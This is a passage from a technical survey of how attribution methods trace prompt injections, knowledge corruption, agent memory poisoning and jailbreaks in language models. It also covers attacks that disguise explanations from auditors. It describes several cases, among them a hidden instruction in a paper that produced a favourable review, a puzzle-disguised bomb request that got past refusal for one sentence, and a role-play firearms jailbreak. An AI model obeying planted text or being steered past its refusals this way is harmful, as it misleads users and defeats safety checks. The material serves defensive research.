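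AttnTrace also located planted text behind answers from closed models such as GPT-5, whose attention weights are not public. It gave the context and the answer to Llama-3.1-8B and used that model's attention instead. It found 92% of the injected passages and 97% of the false texts behind GPT-5's answers. This is useful in practice, but strictly it explains how Llama, rather than GPT-5, would connect the answer to the context. It probably works because planted text tends to state the wrong answer openly, so almost any capable model would link the two. The method might miss an attack that exploited a quirk of one model.

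In a case study, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review a research paper containing a hidden instruction to write a favourable review. The review strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace, again using Llama, ranked the passage with the instruction first among all the passages in the paper, which was about 18,000 words long.

### Looking for the planted text directly

Each of these methods ranks the passages of any context, including a clean one, so a high rank doesn't mean that a passage is malicious. Wang and colleagues combined AttnTrace with DataSentinel, a detector of injected instructions. By itself, the detector flagged every long context, clean or malicious. When it examined only AttnTrace's top three passages, it raised false alarms on 6% of clean contexts and missed 0% to 21% of malicious ones, depending on the type of attack.

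Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, do without attribution. PromptLocate asks which words look planted, and it never runs the attacked model:

1. Cut each sentence into phrases wherever two neighbouring words differ enough in meaning.
2. Use a version of DataSentinel, retrained on fragments, to find the earliest phrase at which the text so far looks contaminated. Remove that phrase and repeat until the rest looks clean.
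3. Check the text after each removed instruction for material that belongs with it, such as data the instruction refers to. A small language model tests whether this material makes the following text less predictable.

On seven prompt injection attacks, the located text matched the planted text almost exactly. Average scores ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 on a measure of shared word sequences, where 1 is a perfect match. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and the one-at-a-time method scored between 0.21 and 0.78.

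That comparison puts attribution at a disadvantage. Half of the attribution variants marked only the highest-ranked phrase, though a planted prompt often covers several phrases. Some attacks also failed to make the model carry out the planted task, which left little in the response for an explainer to trace. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this second problem.

PromptLocate looks for instructions, so it isn't suited to knowledge corruption, in which the malicious text is a false statement written as ordinary prose. It also did poorly when Wang and colleagues ran it on long documents. On MuSiQue, about 1,093 of the 1,173 tokens it marked were clean, perhaps because its detector wasn't trained on contexts that long. For a short web page or email, PromptLocate looks like the better choice. Attribution is more useful for long contexts and false facts, but only after the attack has produced a wrong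 answer.

### Agents that read and act

An agent is a language model that uses tools and takes actions, so planted text can cause it to take harmful actions as well as give wrong answers. AgentDojo is a set of simulated tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls. With GPT-4o as the agent, PromptLocate scored 0.96 on banking tasks and between 0.81 and 0.87 in the other three environments. The attack succeeded between 23% and 92% of the time, depending on the environment, and deleting the text PromptLocate found reduced this to 6% or less.

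TracLLM's tests included an agent that works with health records and consults its memory of past tasks. The attacker planted three records among the 50 that the agent retrieved. The five records that TracLLM ranked highest included at least 98% of the planted ones. Deleting those five reduced the attack's success rate, which had been between 74% and 93%, to at most 7%. AttnTrace also did well on this kind of attack.

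Each of these tests traces a single step, from a memory or a tool result to the agent's next action. Over a longer task, the link can be indirect. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The second statement follows from the first, so ContextCite may not trace it to any sentence in the context. Similarly, an agent might read an instruction planted in a web page, write it into a plan and act on the plan later. Deleting the web page while keeping the plan fixed would hardly change the probability of the action.

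An investigator would have to trace the action to the plan and then the plan to the page. AT2 can already attribute an answer to the model's own written reasoning, which would help with the first step. But errors accumulate with each step. If each were traced correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, a sequence of five would be entirely correct only 59% of the time.

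## Jailbreak prompts traced through a linearised network

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The attacker writes the whole prompt, unlike in prompt injection, where malicious text is hidden among other people's documents. An investigator can still delete sentences and watch the output, but the shortened prompt may no longer contain a harmful request. Deletion also doesn't show why the model didn't refuse. Several research groups have therefore looked for the cause among the model's internal features instead of the words of the prompt.

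### Making a network linear at one prompt

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers use neurons to process it at each token. The network is nonlinear because its neurons apply nonlinear functions, its attention weights depend on the text, and its normalisation steps divide the numbers by their overall size.

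Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with each of these separately. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Their method builds a surrogate for one prompt:

1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive on any given token, and many respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of weapons.
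2. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and normalisation factors. Freeze them at those values.
3. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLP layer, add the difference back as a constant. This constant is an error term.

With these corrections, the surrogate's output is identical to the model's on this prompt. The input to each feature t is now a weighted sum over everything that feeds into it:

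hₜ = Σₛ aₛ · wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. Tokens and error terms contribute to the sum in the same way. A feature becomes active when its input passes a threshold, and these thresholds are the only nonlinearity left.

The linearised network relies heavily on error terms to match the original model. Without them, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, had 30 million features and still left an average reconstruction error of 21.7%.

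### Tracing influence from the prompt to the output

An attribution graph shows these sums as a network of arrows. The arrow from s to t has the value aₛ · wₛₜ, the contribution of s to t on this prompt. To find a word's influence on the output, the method follows every path from the word to the output.

Suppose the score for a refusal receives +3 from a "harmful request" feature and +1 from an error term. The feature receives +2 from a word in the prompt and +2 from another error term. The feature supplies 75% of the input to the refusal, and the word supplies 50% of the input to the feature, so the word's influence on the refusal is 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%. The other 62.5% comes from error terms, which have no inputs, so we can't trace it further.

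With thousands of features, the same calculation uses a matrix A that holds each arrow's share of its target's input. The total influence over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The shares use absolute values, so a large influence can mean that a word promoted the refusal or that it opposed it. The signs of the individual arrows show which.

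Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the token it came from. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question, for example, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model had picked the right option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns as well.

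### Why one jailbreak worked for a sentence

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study a jailbreak that partly worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt asked how to make a bomb but disguised the word "bomb" as a small puzzle. The model solved the puzzle, wrote the word, gave one sentence of general information and then refused to continue.

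For comparison, the researchers first traced how the model refused the undisguised request. The word "bomb" activated features for bombs, which combined with "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These activated features for dangerous requests, and then features for refusal.

In the jailbreak, this chain broke at an early step. The model worked out the parts of the puzzle's answer in parallel, and each part separately raised the probability of the right output. No feature for "bomb" was involved, so nothing triggered a refusal before the model had written the word. Even after it wrote the word, the features for bombs and for a how-to request were active but did not combine into "make a bomb" until the model had restated the request in its own answer. By then it was mid-sentence, and it usually finished the sentence before refusing.

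Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing features in the real model. They could make the model refuse immediately by strongly activating a "make a bomb" feature at the point where it had just written the disguised word. This required ten times the feature's later activation, and a change that large might cause a refusal whether or not the feature normally plays this role. But they also activated features that respond to "bomb" in general, at a range of strengths, and never raised the probability of refusal above 6%. This makes it more likely that the model initially failed to refuse because it had not combined "make" and "bomb".

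A second test showed that the graph misses some effects because it doesn't trace how features change attention. Features that mark the start of a new sentence seemed to help trigger the late refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues switched these features off with attention frozen, the model still refused, but more directly. When they let attention respond to the change, the model kept complying. The features therefore mattered mainly through their effect on attention.

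The graph also can't show directly why a refusal did not happen, because it contains only active features. Lindsey and colleagues had to find the missing features by comparing the jailbreak with the refused request. This comparison is easier to set up for a jailbreak than for an attacked photograph, because the investigator can usually write the harmful request in plain words and use it as the reference input.

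This was a selected success. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Matching an output and predicting a change

The surrogate in an attribution graph matches the model's output by construction, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. The *detached Jacobian* makes this easier to see, because its match is nearly perfect. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, observed that each operation in many language models has the form A(x) · x, where the matrix A itself depends on the input x. Freezing every A at its value for one prompt x* turns the whole network into a sum with one matrix per token:

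y* = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺(x*) · xᵢ*

Here xᵢ* is the list of numbers for token i and y* is the model's output before it becomes a word. No second network or error term is needed. For models with up to 14 billion parameters, Golden reproduced the output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

But the formula holds only at that exact input. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, notes that the matrices will be extremely different a short distance away.

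A one-number example shows how both can be true. The function f(x) = x · x outputs 9 at x = 3. Freezing the first factor at 3 gives the linear function 3x, which also outputs 9 there. If x rises to 3.1, the true output is 9.61 but the frozen function gives 9.3, so it predicts only about half of the change. The ordinary derivative at 3 is 6. Multiplying it by the input gives 18 instead of 9, but the Taylor approximation 9 + 6(x − 3) predicts 9.6 at x = 3.1.

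Golden found that the ordinary Jacobian, the matrix of the model's derivatives, failed to reproduce the output. It lacks only the constant term that a Taylor approximation would add, so it can still be a good guide to small changes, as the example shows.

The tiny error with which Golden's matrices reproduce the network's output doesn't show that they identify causes, because matching a single output is very easy. For any nonzero input x and output y, the matrix y xᵀ / ‖x‖² turns x into y exactly, yet it contains no other information about the network. Golden's matrices do contain more, since they come from the network's own operations and their largest components correspond to words related to the text.

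Golden's earlier version suggests that the approximation's accuracy near the original input matters less for language models, because their inputs are separate tokens and never shift by a tiny amount. But this makes the problem worse for diagnosis, because an investigator wants to know what the model would have done with a different word, and changing a word is a large change to the input.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well their surrogate predicts changes. They switched off features one at a time in 20 prompts and compared the effects on other features with the influence scores, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also compared how a change spreads through the surrogate and through the real model. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

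Some of this agreement comes from the design of the test, because with attention frozen, a change to one feature is almost certain to have the predicted direct effect on the next. The effect on the model's final output is therefore more informative.

Predicting the model's response to a new prompt is an even harder test of the graph. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a differently disguised version of the bomb request, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. The researchers expected the usual reason, but the graph contained no features specific to making a bomb, and the word "make" had little influence. This suggested that the model would still refuse if "make" were replaced with "detect". It did, although it answered the same harmless question when "bomb" was disguised as in the first jailbreak.

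### What the error terms can hide

The same graph did not explain why the model refused. When the researchers traced the harmful-request features backwards, they mostly reached error terms. They suspected that the disguise resembled attacks the model had learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence for this.

This may be a common problem with jailbreaks, because a transcoder learns from ordinary text and a disguised request looks unlike most of it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a scrambled request for malicious code. The graph was least complete at the scrambled words, where nearly everything was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

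Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of errors. *Completeness* is the average share of a node's inputs that comes from features or tokens instead of error terms, weighted by the node's influence. The *replacement score* is the share of the total influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens instead of at error terms. This score was 37.5% in the small example above.

Zenity Labs' *Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs* reports both scores for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a prompt that placed a politically sensitive question inside a mock document. Completeness was 0.87, but the replacement score was 0.45. The replacement score can be much lower because errors accumulate along a path. If 87% of the input at each step came from known sources, only about 43% of the influence would remain after six steps.

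Zenity Labs often found clear features near the input and near the output, but no clear connection between them. The features near the output did affect the answer. By default, the model's answer avoided the sensitive events, and tripling a group of features related to regret made it refuse outright. But a feature that fires just before the answer gives little information about which words in the prompt led to it.

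Zenity Labs' *Appendix* describes one attempt to bridge this gap, using a graph for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. In the graph, an uninterpretable feature linked an early part of the conversation to the features behind the answer. Doubling this feature changed partial compliance to a strong refusal. However, the replacement score was only 0.28, and according to the appendix, the feature may not be the real link but only correlated with a path through the error terms.

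Suppose an unknown process causes the refusal by pushing the network's activations in a certain direction. A feature that plays no part in that process could still represent a similar direction, so boosting the feature would also cause a refusal. This intervention shows that the feature can change the answer, but not that it did so in the original run.

Switching features off one at a time can also miss a cause. Zenity Labs reversed the sign of two features on another prompt, which the model had refused. As in the OR case from the worked example, the model still refused when either feature was reversed alone, but complied when both were reversed.

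That prompt was half of a pair that comes close to a test with a known answer. The second prompt contained a few extra, harmless-looking words, and the model complied with it. Nothing else differed, so the extra words caused the change. The graph contained features for those words, but reversing the features did not restore the refusal, and the investigators could not trace how the words had made the model comply.

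### The fewest changes that restore refusal

In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) present LOCA, a method based on intervention. LOCA takes a request the model refused and a jailbreak that got the same request answered. It then looks for a small set of changes to the model's internal state that makes the jailbreak fail.

Each change affects one token, at one layer, along one direction v. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a network much like a transcoder that breaks the internal state into recognisable features. If h′ is the state at a token of the jailbreak and h is the state at a matching token of the refused request, the change replaces the part of h′ along v with the corresponding part of h. LOCA proceeds as follows:

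1. Match the tokens of the two prompts by stretching or shrinking the refused request to the length of the jailbreak.
2. Measure how far the model's probabilities for its first output token are from those for the refused request. The measure D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.
3. For every token and direction, estimate the effect of a change on D as (∇D · v) × ((h − h′) · v).
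4. Make the change with the largest estimated reduction.
5. Recalculate the gradient and repeat, up to 20 times.

Like the earlier linear attributions, the estimate in step 3 multiplies a gradient by the difference from a reference input, which here is the refused request. Step 5 allows for interactions, since the value of a second change can depend on the first.

Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on jailbreaks from a collection of 10,800 attacks made with 35 methods. The table shows roughly where in each network LOCA became effective and how many changes it needed on average.

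| Model | Layer | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Early layers | 6–8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 36 and later | 9 |

Kumar and Ahuja adapted two earlier methods to the task, but both usually failed even after 20 changes. These methods average the gradient over all tokens and choose every change at the start. LOCA did worse on Gemma-2 when Kumar and Ahuja made it choose every change at the start, with or without the averaging, so a single linear ranking was not enough.

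The linear estimates were fairly accurate. Across 28,000 changes in Llama, the predicted and actual effects on D had a correlation of 0.81, with the largest errors in the earliest layer tested. This accuracy may be partly because each change is small, affecting one direction at one token. The correlation covers only changes that LOCA selected, so it doesn't show how many useful changes the estimates missed. Choosing the best change at each step also doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set.

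A bigger weakness is the definition of refusal. LOCA counts a refusal as restored when the model's first token matches the first token of its original refusal, but some jailbreaks lead the model to open with the same word and comply later. The first words already matched in 10% of the Llama pairs and 5.5% of the Gemma-2 pairs. In those cases D starts near zero, so LOCA has little to correct, and the test can record a refusal that never happened. Kumar and Ahuja also used an automatic grader to judge complete answers for 50 Llama jailbreaks, and LOCA still beat the other two methods at every layer.

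### Does restoring refusal explain the jailbreak?

Kumar and Ahuja examined one case in detail, a role-play jailbreak that obtained advice on acquiring illegal firearms. At layer 11 of Llama, strengthening a feature that responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to requests for computer code was enough to counter the jailbreak. They concluded that the attack had suppressed the signal of harm and made the request resemble harmless programming.

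At layer 3, the same jailbreak needed five changes, which were much harder to understand. They involved features for generic text, website notices and descriptions of chemical companies. The last one strengthened a feature for harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread that feature. The changes did restore refusal, but they explain little because the features are so hard to interpret.

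LOCA worked equally well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the tokens of the two requests at random. They suggest this is because most words in the refused request carry a similar safety signal. If it doesn't matter which word of the refused request supplies the replacement, we can't infer from LOCA's changes that the attacker substituted one particular word for another.

In that case, LOCA may partly be finding efficient places to insert a general signal to refuse. Similarly, the smallest correction to a network record can fix its label without touching the features the attacker changed. To test this, one could make the same changes while the model answers harmless prompts of the same form. If it refused those too, we would learn more from the changes about how refusal works in general than about this jailbreak.

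### Why non-linear probes test a different claim

Kirch, Field and Casper (2025), who compiled the attacks that LOCA uses, took a different approach in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal state whether a jailbreak will succeed, then changed that state in the direction a probe indicated. Changes guided by non-linear probes had stronger effects than those guided by linear ones.

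A linear probe's failure is not necessarily evidence against linear diagnosis, because the probe has to use the same weights for every prompt, while a local approximation is recalculated for each one. Suppose two internal features, a and b, are each either +1 or −1, and a jailbreak succeeds when they have the same sign, so the score for success is a · b. Over the four combinations, the best linear probe gives both features a weight of zero, so it can't predict which jailbreaks succeed.

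The local gradient still gives a sensible answer for each prompt. At (1, 1) the gradient is (1, 1), so lowering either feature weakens the attack. At (−1, −1) it is (−1, −1), so raising either feature weakens the attack. A non-linear probe could learn both cases.

The result is therefore evidence that no single linear direction explains every jailbreak. It fits another finding by Kirch and colleagues, that different attacks work through different mechanisms. Kumar and Ahuja explain each jailbreak separately for the same reason. The result doesn't show how accurate a linear approximation is at one prompt, but it suggests that investigators shouldn't reuse the weights from one jailbreak to diagnose another. A direct comparison would use local gradients and both kinds of probe to guide internal changes of equal size on the same jailbreaks, then count how often each method restores a complete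 refusal.

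## Attacks that also disguise the explanation

In most of the tests so far, the attacker wanted to change the output and had no reason to care about the explanation. But if someone uses attributions to detect attacks, the attacker benefits from keeping them normal.

### An alarm based on the spread of attributions

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ML-LOO*, noticed that an attack too slight to see in an image can visibly change its attribution map. They computed leave-one-out scores for the predicted class's probability, with zero as the filler, and found that the scores were more spread out on attacked images. Their statistic is the interquartile range:

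IQR = (75th percentile of the scores) − (25th percentile of the scores)

An image whose IQR exceeds a threshold counts as attacked. The alarm doesn't need the original image, but it also doesn't locate the attack.

Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into regions where the model is unstable. Part of the effect may have a simpler cause, which is the way probability depends on the score. With two classes, a small change s in the score changes the probability p by about p(1 − p)s. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Many attacks stop just past the decision boundary, where p is near 0.5, so leave-one-out scores would be up to 25 times larger there than at p = 0.99, even if the score were exactly linear.

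An attack that goes well past the decision boundary avoids this, and the IQR of the output's attributions failed to detect such high-confidence attacks. ML-LOO therefore also measures the spread of attributions for neurons in the middle layers. A logistic regression trained on clean and attacked images combines these measurements.

The table gives detection rates for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. C&W searches for a perturbation of small Euclidean length, JSMA changes a few pixels, and the Boundary attack uses only the model's decisions.

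| Attack | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82% | 99% |
| PGD | 96% | 98% |
| C&W | 86% | 98% |
| DeepFool | 89% | 96% |
| Boundary | 92% | 99% |
| JSMA | 46% | 82% |

These high rates depend on the network and the training data. On two of the other networks, ML-LOO detected only 33% of C&W attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. When Yang and colleagues trained the detector on C&W attacks alone, it still caught 96% of DeepFool attacks at a 5% false alarm rate, but only 48% of PGD attacks and 14% of FGSM attacks.

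Even a 1% false alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. If one image in a thousand is attacked and the detector catches 96% of attacks, only about one alarm in 11 is real.

The clean images in the test were also the originals of the attacked ones, and the network had labelled all the originals correctly. The test therefore included no ordinary mistakes, but an investigator who finds a wrong label wants to know whether an attack or an ordinary mistake caused it. The model often has low confidence when it makes an ordinary mistake, so its attributions may be spread out then too.

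Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. This attacker fooled both the network and the detector on 36% of images, with perturbations more than three times as long as without a detector. The detector therefore made the attack harder, but 36% is a lower bound on such an attacker's possible success rate, because the attack targeted only an approximation of the IQR. The detector is also slow, because it needs one run of the model per input value, or 3,072 runs for a CIFAR-10 image.

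### Asking for proof of the features that matter

An analyst can also use an explanation to decide what to verify. *Detecting Potential Local Adversarial Examples for Human-Interpretable Defense* (Renard, Laugel and colleagues, 2018) considers an insurer whose model decides who gets credit insurance. An applicant might lie about age or income, and the insurer can't check the model's label because any default would come later. The paper proposes fitting a local surrogate to the nearest parts of the decision boundary and asking the applicant for proof of the features the surrogate ranks highest.

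Their surrogate is a small decision tree rather than a weighted sum. They give one example, in which changing an applicant's age from 47 to 46 turned a rejection into an acceptance. The surrogate ranked age third, with an importance of 0.10, behind credit amount at 0.43 and credit history at 0.28. An analyst who checked the top three features would have found the changed age, but one example is little evidence of how often this would work.

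A birth certificate supplies the feature's original value, so the check can show that someone altered the feature, while the ranking alone shows only that the feature mattered. This works only for features that describe something outside the input, such as income. It doesn't work for pixels, because no document records their original values. An applicant who knows which features the insurer checks can lie about others instead.

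### Two threats to an explanation

In an explanation-preserving attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model makes an error while the explanation still looks normal. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) demonstrated this on four datasets. The attacked classifiers gave the wrong label chosen by the attacker, with explanations that still resembled those for the original class. (In the reverse attack, the explanation changes and the label stays, as Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, showed for detectors of synthetic music.)

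An attack may leave the explanation looking normal even if the attacker doesn't try to disguise it. An attack on a linear model doesn't change the gradient, and if it changes many pixels slightly, each pixel's contribution measured from a blank image hardly changes either. A normal-looking explanation is therefore weak evidence that nobody altered the input.

The other threat comes from the model's owner. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers a company that wants to get a discriminatory model past an auditor and deploy it. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial records, which are often easy to tell from real ones. The owner can therefore build a model that discriminates on real records but not on artificial ones.

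Slack and colleagues built models meant to decide only by race or gender on real records, and by a harmless decoy feature on the artificial ones. The table shows how often the decoy replaced the sensitive feature as the top feature in the explanation, and how often the SHAP version still made the discriminatory decision.

| Dataset | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Discriminatory decision kept, SHAP version |
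|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to mislead LIME always kept the discriminatory decision. The SHAP results are less clear-cut because the models built to mislead SHAP sometimes made a different decision. In those cases, the model had misclassified a real record as artificial and used the decoy, so an explanation that names the decoy is correct. This applies to at least a quarter of the records in Communities and Crime.

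In an explanation-preserving attack, someone alters one input to an honestly built model and causes it to give a wrong output. The owner's attack consists entirely of the false explanation. Nobody has altered the input, and the output is what the owner intended, so there is no adversarial example to diagnose.

The two kinds of attack also need different defences. Sarpong and Commey recommend restricting LIME and SHAP to realistic samples, which the rule-following samples for network traffic partly achieve. This should help against a dishonest owner, whose model must distinguish artificial records from real ones to treat them differently. Slack and colleagues found that their attack failed when the model was poor at recognising artificial records. Realistic samples don't stop an explanation-preserving attack, because it doesn't depend on the model behaving oddly on unrealistic inputs.

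Using several explainers may help against an attacker who targets only one. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) proposes averaging their explanations, though it does so to defend against attacks that change the explanation. An attacker who knows all the explainers could target the average.

Searching for the smallest correction instead doesn't remove the threat from the model's owner. In *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained a model for which one such search found corrections of nearly equal size for two groups, 35.7 and 35.3 on average. A small change to the second group's inputs, known only to the owner, cut that group's average to 1.8.

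An attacker can also combine the threats by tampering with the model during training and later triggering the tampering with a marked input. In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) found no defence that clearly addressed this. They also describe a study in which manipulated explanations deceived many of the 140 people who judged whether a model had classified texts correctly.

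### A classifier that votes

Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, give what they describe as the first provable protection against explanation-preserving attacks. It applies to a particular kind of classifier, which works as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the input's d components, each containing k of them, and mask the rest.
2. Run an ordinary model, called the base model, on each subset and count its label as one vote.
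3. Output the label with the most votes.

People already use such classifiers as a defence, because an attacker who alters a few components can change only the votes of subsets that contain them. EnsembleSHAP reuses the votes as an explanation. The score of component i is

αᵢ = (1/d) · (share of the subsets containing i that vote for the output)

The scores add up to the output's share of all the votes. Wang and Jia prove that the scores rank the components in the same order as the voting classifier's Shapley values.

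Suppose a review has five words, A to E, and the base model classifies each of the ten possible pairs of words. Originally, it labels AB and CD "negative" and the other eight pairs "positive". An attacker replaces word E, and the model now labels all four pairs containing E "negative". This changes the majority vote to "negative", six to four.

| Word | Its "negative" pairs before | Its "negative" pairs after | Score for "negative" after |
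|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.10 |
| B | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.10 |
| C | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.10 |
| D | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.10 |
| E | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.20 |

The altered word ranks first, and the scores add up to 0.6, the share of "negative" votes. Because every subset has the same size, a linear approximation fitted to the same ten votes, all counted equally, would rank the words in the same order as EnsembleSHAP.

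### The certified detection size

In this example, the attacker could not have kept E out of first place with any replacement, even one designed to disguise the attack. "Positive" led by six votes, and each switched vote cuts the lead by two, so the attacker had to switch at least three pairs. Each of those pairs contains the altered word and adds 0.05 to its score for "negative", so that score must reach at least 0.15. An unaltered word starts at no more than 0.05 and shares only one pair with the altered word, so it can reach at most 0.10.

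Wang and Jia generalise this argument. Suppose an attacker may alter up to T components and the explanation lists the e highest-ranked ones. The certified detection size is a number r such that the list includes at least r altered components whenever an attack within that limit changes the label. Dividing r by T gives the certified detection rate, a guaranteed minimum for the share of altered components that the explanation lists.

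If fewer than r altered components were on the list, at least T − r + 1 would be missing from it, and at least e − r + 1 unaltered ones would be on it. As in the example, the proof compares two bounds: a lower bound on the highest score among the missing altered components, and an upper bound on the lowest score among the unaltered ones on the list. If the first bound is larger, such a list is impossible. The guarantee is stronger when the original vote is lopsided, the subsets are small, and no unaltered component already has a high score for the wrong label.

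It also rests on several assumptions:

- The attacker alters at most T components and doesn't change how many there are. The proof therefore covers replaced words but not, as it stands, inserted ones.
- The base model is the same before and after the attack.
- The bounds come from a random sample of subsets, so they hold with a chosen confidence, 99% by default.
- The calculation uses the votes on the original input. An investigator who has only the attacked input can compute the ranking, but not the guarantee for that case.

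Within these limits, the attacker can know everything about the classifier and the explainer. TracLLM's guarantee, by contrast, covers only two idealised patterns of influence.

### How much the guarantee promises

Wang and Jia computed certified rates for three sets of photographs. They used square patches as the components, kept 5% of them in each subset, and listed the top 5% in the explanation.

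| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | One altered patch | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| ImageNette | 94% | 96% | 89% | 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

On ImageNette, about 4.2 of the five altered patches would have to appear on the list on average, compared with 0.25 for a random list. No explainer in the earlier image tests came close to 4.2, although those attackers weren't trying to disguise the explanation.

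However, the certified rates probably include many images whose label the attack could not change. One patch appears in 5% of the subsets, so altering it can switch at most 5% of the votes and overcome a lead of at most 10 percentage points. Five patches appear in about 23% of the subsets and can overcome a lead of up to about 45 points. If the original lead is larger, the label cannot change and the guarantee holds trivially. A high rate therefore probably reflects, in part, how hard the classifier is to fool. A rate for only the images whose label an attacker could change would be more informative.

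On text, the certified rate rose when the explanation listed more words and fell when the attacker could alter more of them.

### Recovery in ordinary attacks

Wang and Jia also measured how many altered words EnsembleSHAP found in actual attacks on text classifiers. In the backdoor attack, they trained the base model to react to a trigger word and inserted that word three times into each test text. In the other attack, they replaced words with synonyms until the label changed. The table shows how many of the altered words EnsembleSHAP ranked in its top ten.

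| Attack | Dataset | EnsembleSHAP | Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | SST-2 (short film reviews) | 100% | 99% | 50% |
| Backdoor | IMDb (long film reviews) | 93% | 61% | 9% |
| Backdoor | AG News | 98% | 94% | 28% |
| Synonyms | SST-2 | 84% | 86% | 57% |
| Synonyms | IMDb | 29% | 24% | 6% |
| Synonyms | AG News | 53% | 52% | 26% |

EnsembleSHAP was best in five of the six rows, though its lead over Shapley values was usually small. The low figures for synonyms on IMDb are partly unavoidable, because the attack replaced about 14 words per review and the list held only ten. LIME did little better than chance on SST-2, where a text has about 21 words and ten words chosen at random would include nearly half of the altered ones.

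The comparison is unfair to LIME and Shapley values. Running them on the voting classifier would have taken too long, so Wang and Jia ran them on the base model, which sees the whole text at once. They then judged the explanations against what had fooled the voting classifier.

These attacks also made no attempt to preserve the explanation. The evidence that EnsembleSHAP resists disguise is therefore the proof, not these recovery rates.

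Another test used a voting classifier that screens prompts for jailbreaks. When the classifier flagged a prompt as harmful, EnsembleSHAP's top ten words overlapped with the harmful request more than LIME's did, but only slightly for two of the three kinds of jailbreak. The test measured how well each method found the words that supported the classifier's correct output. It didn't measure whether EnsembleSHAP could find the text that disguised the request.

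### What it costs

Once the votes are collected, the explanation takes about 0.03 seconds and the certificate less than half a second. Collecting the votes takes a lot of computation: the text classifier ran the base model 1,000 times per input, and the certificates used 10,000 runs. Someone who already uses a voting classifier needs very little extra computation for the explanation. Running LIME on the same classifier with 1,000 altered copies would take a million runs of the base model.

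Voting can also reduce accuracy, because the base model sees only a small part of each input. The 72% on CIFAR-10 is far below the over 95% that ordinary image classifiers achieve. Even with voting, the synonym attack succeeded against 56% to 92% of the texts, depending on the dataset.

### Why the guarantee doesn't extend to LIME on an ordinary model

The guarantee doesn't extend to LIME, even though a weighted sum fitted to the votes gives the same ranking. The proof depends on how the classifier reaches its decision. In a voting classifier, the explanation summarises the same outputs that decide the label. To win the vote, an attacker must switch the votes of subsets that contain altered components, and every switch raises those components' scores.

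An ordinary model assigns the label in a single run on the complete input, but LIME estimates its weights almost entirely from other runs, in which many components of the input are missing. An attack that changes the label of the complete input therefore need not change the outputs of those other runs.

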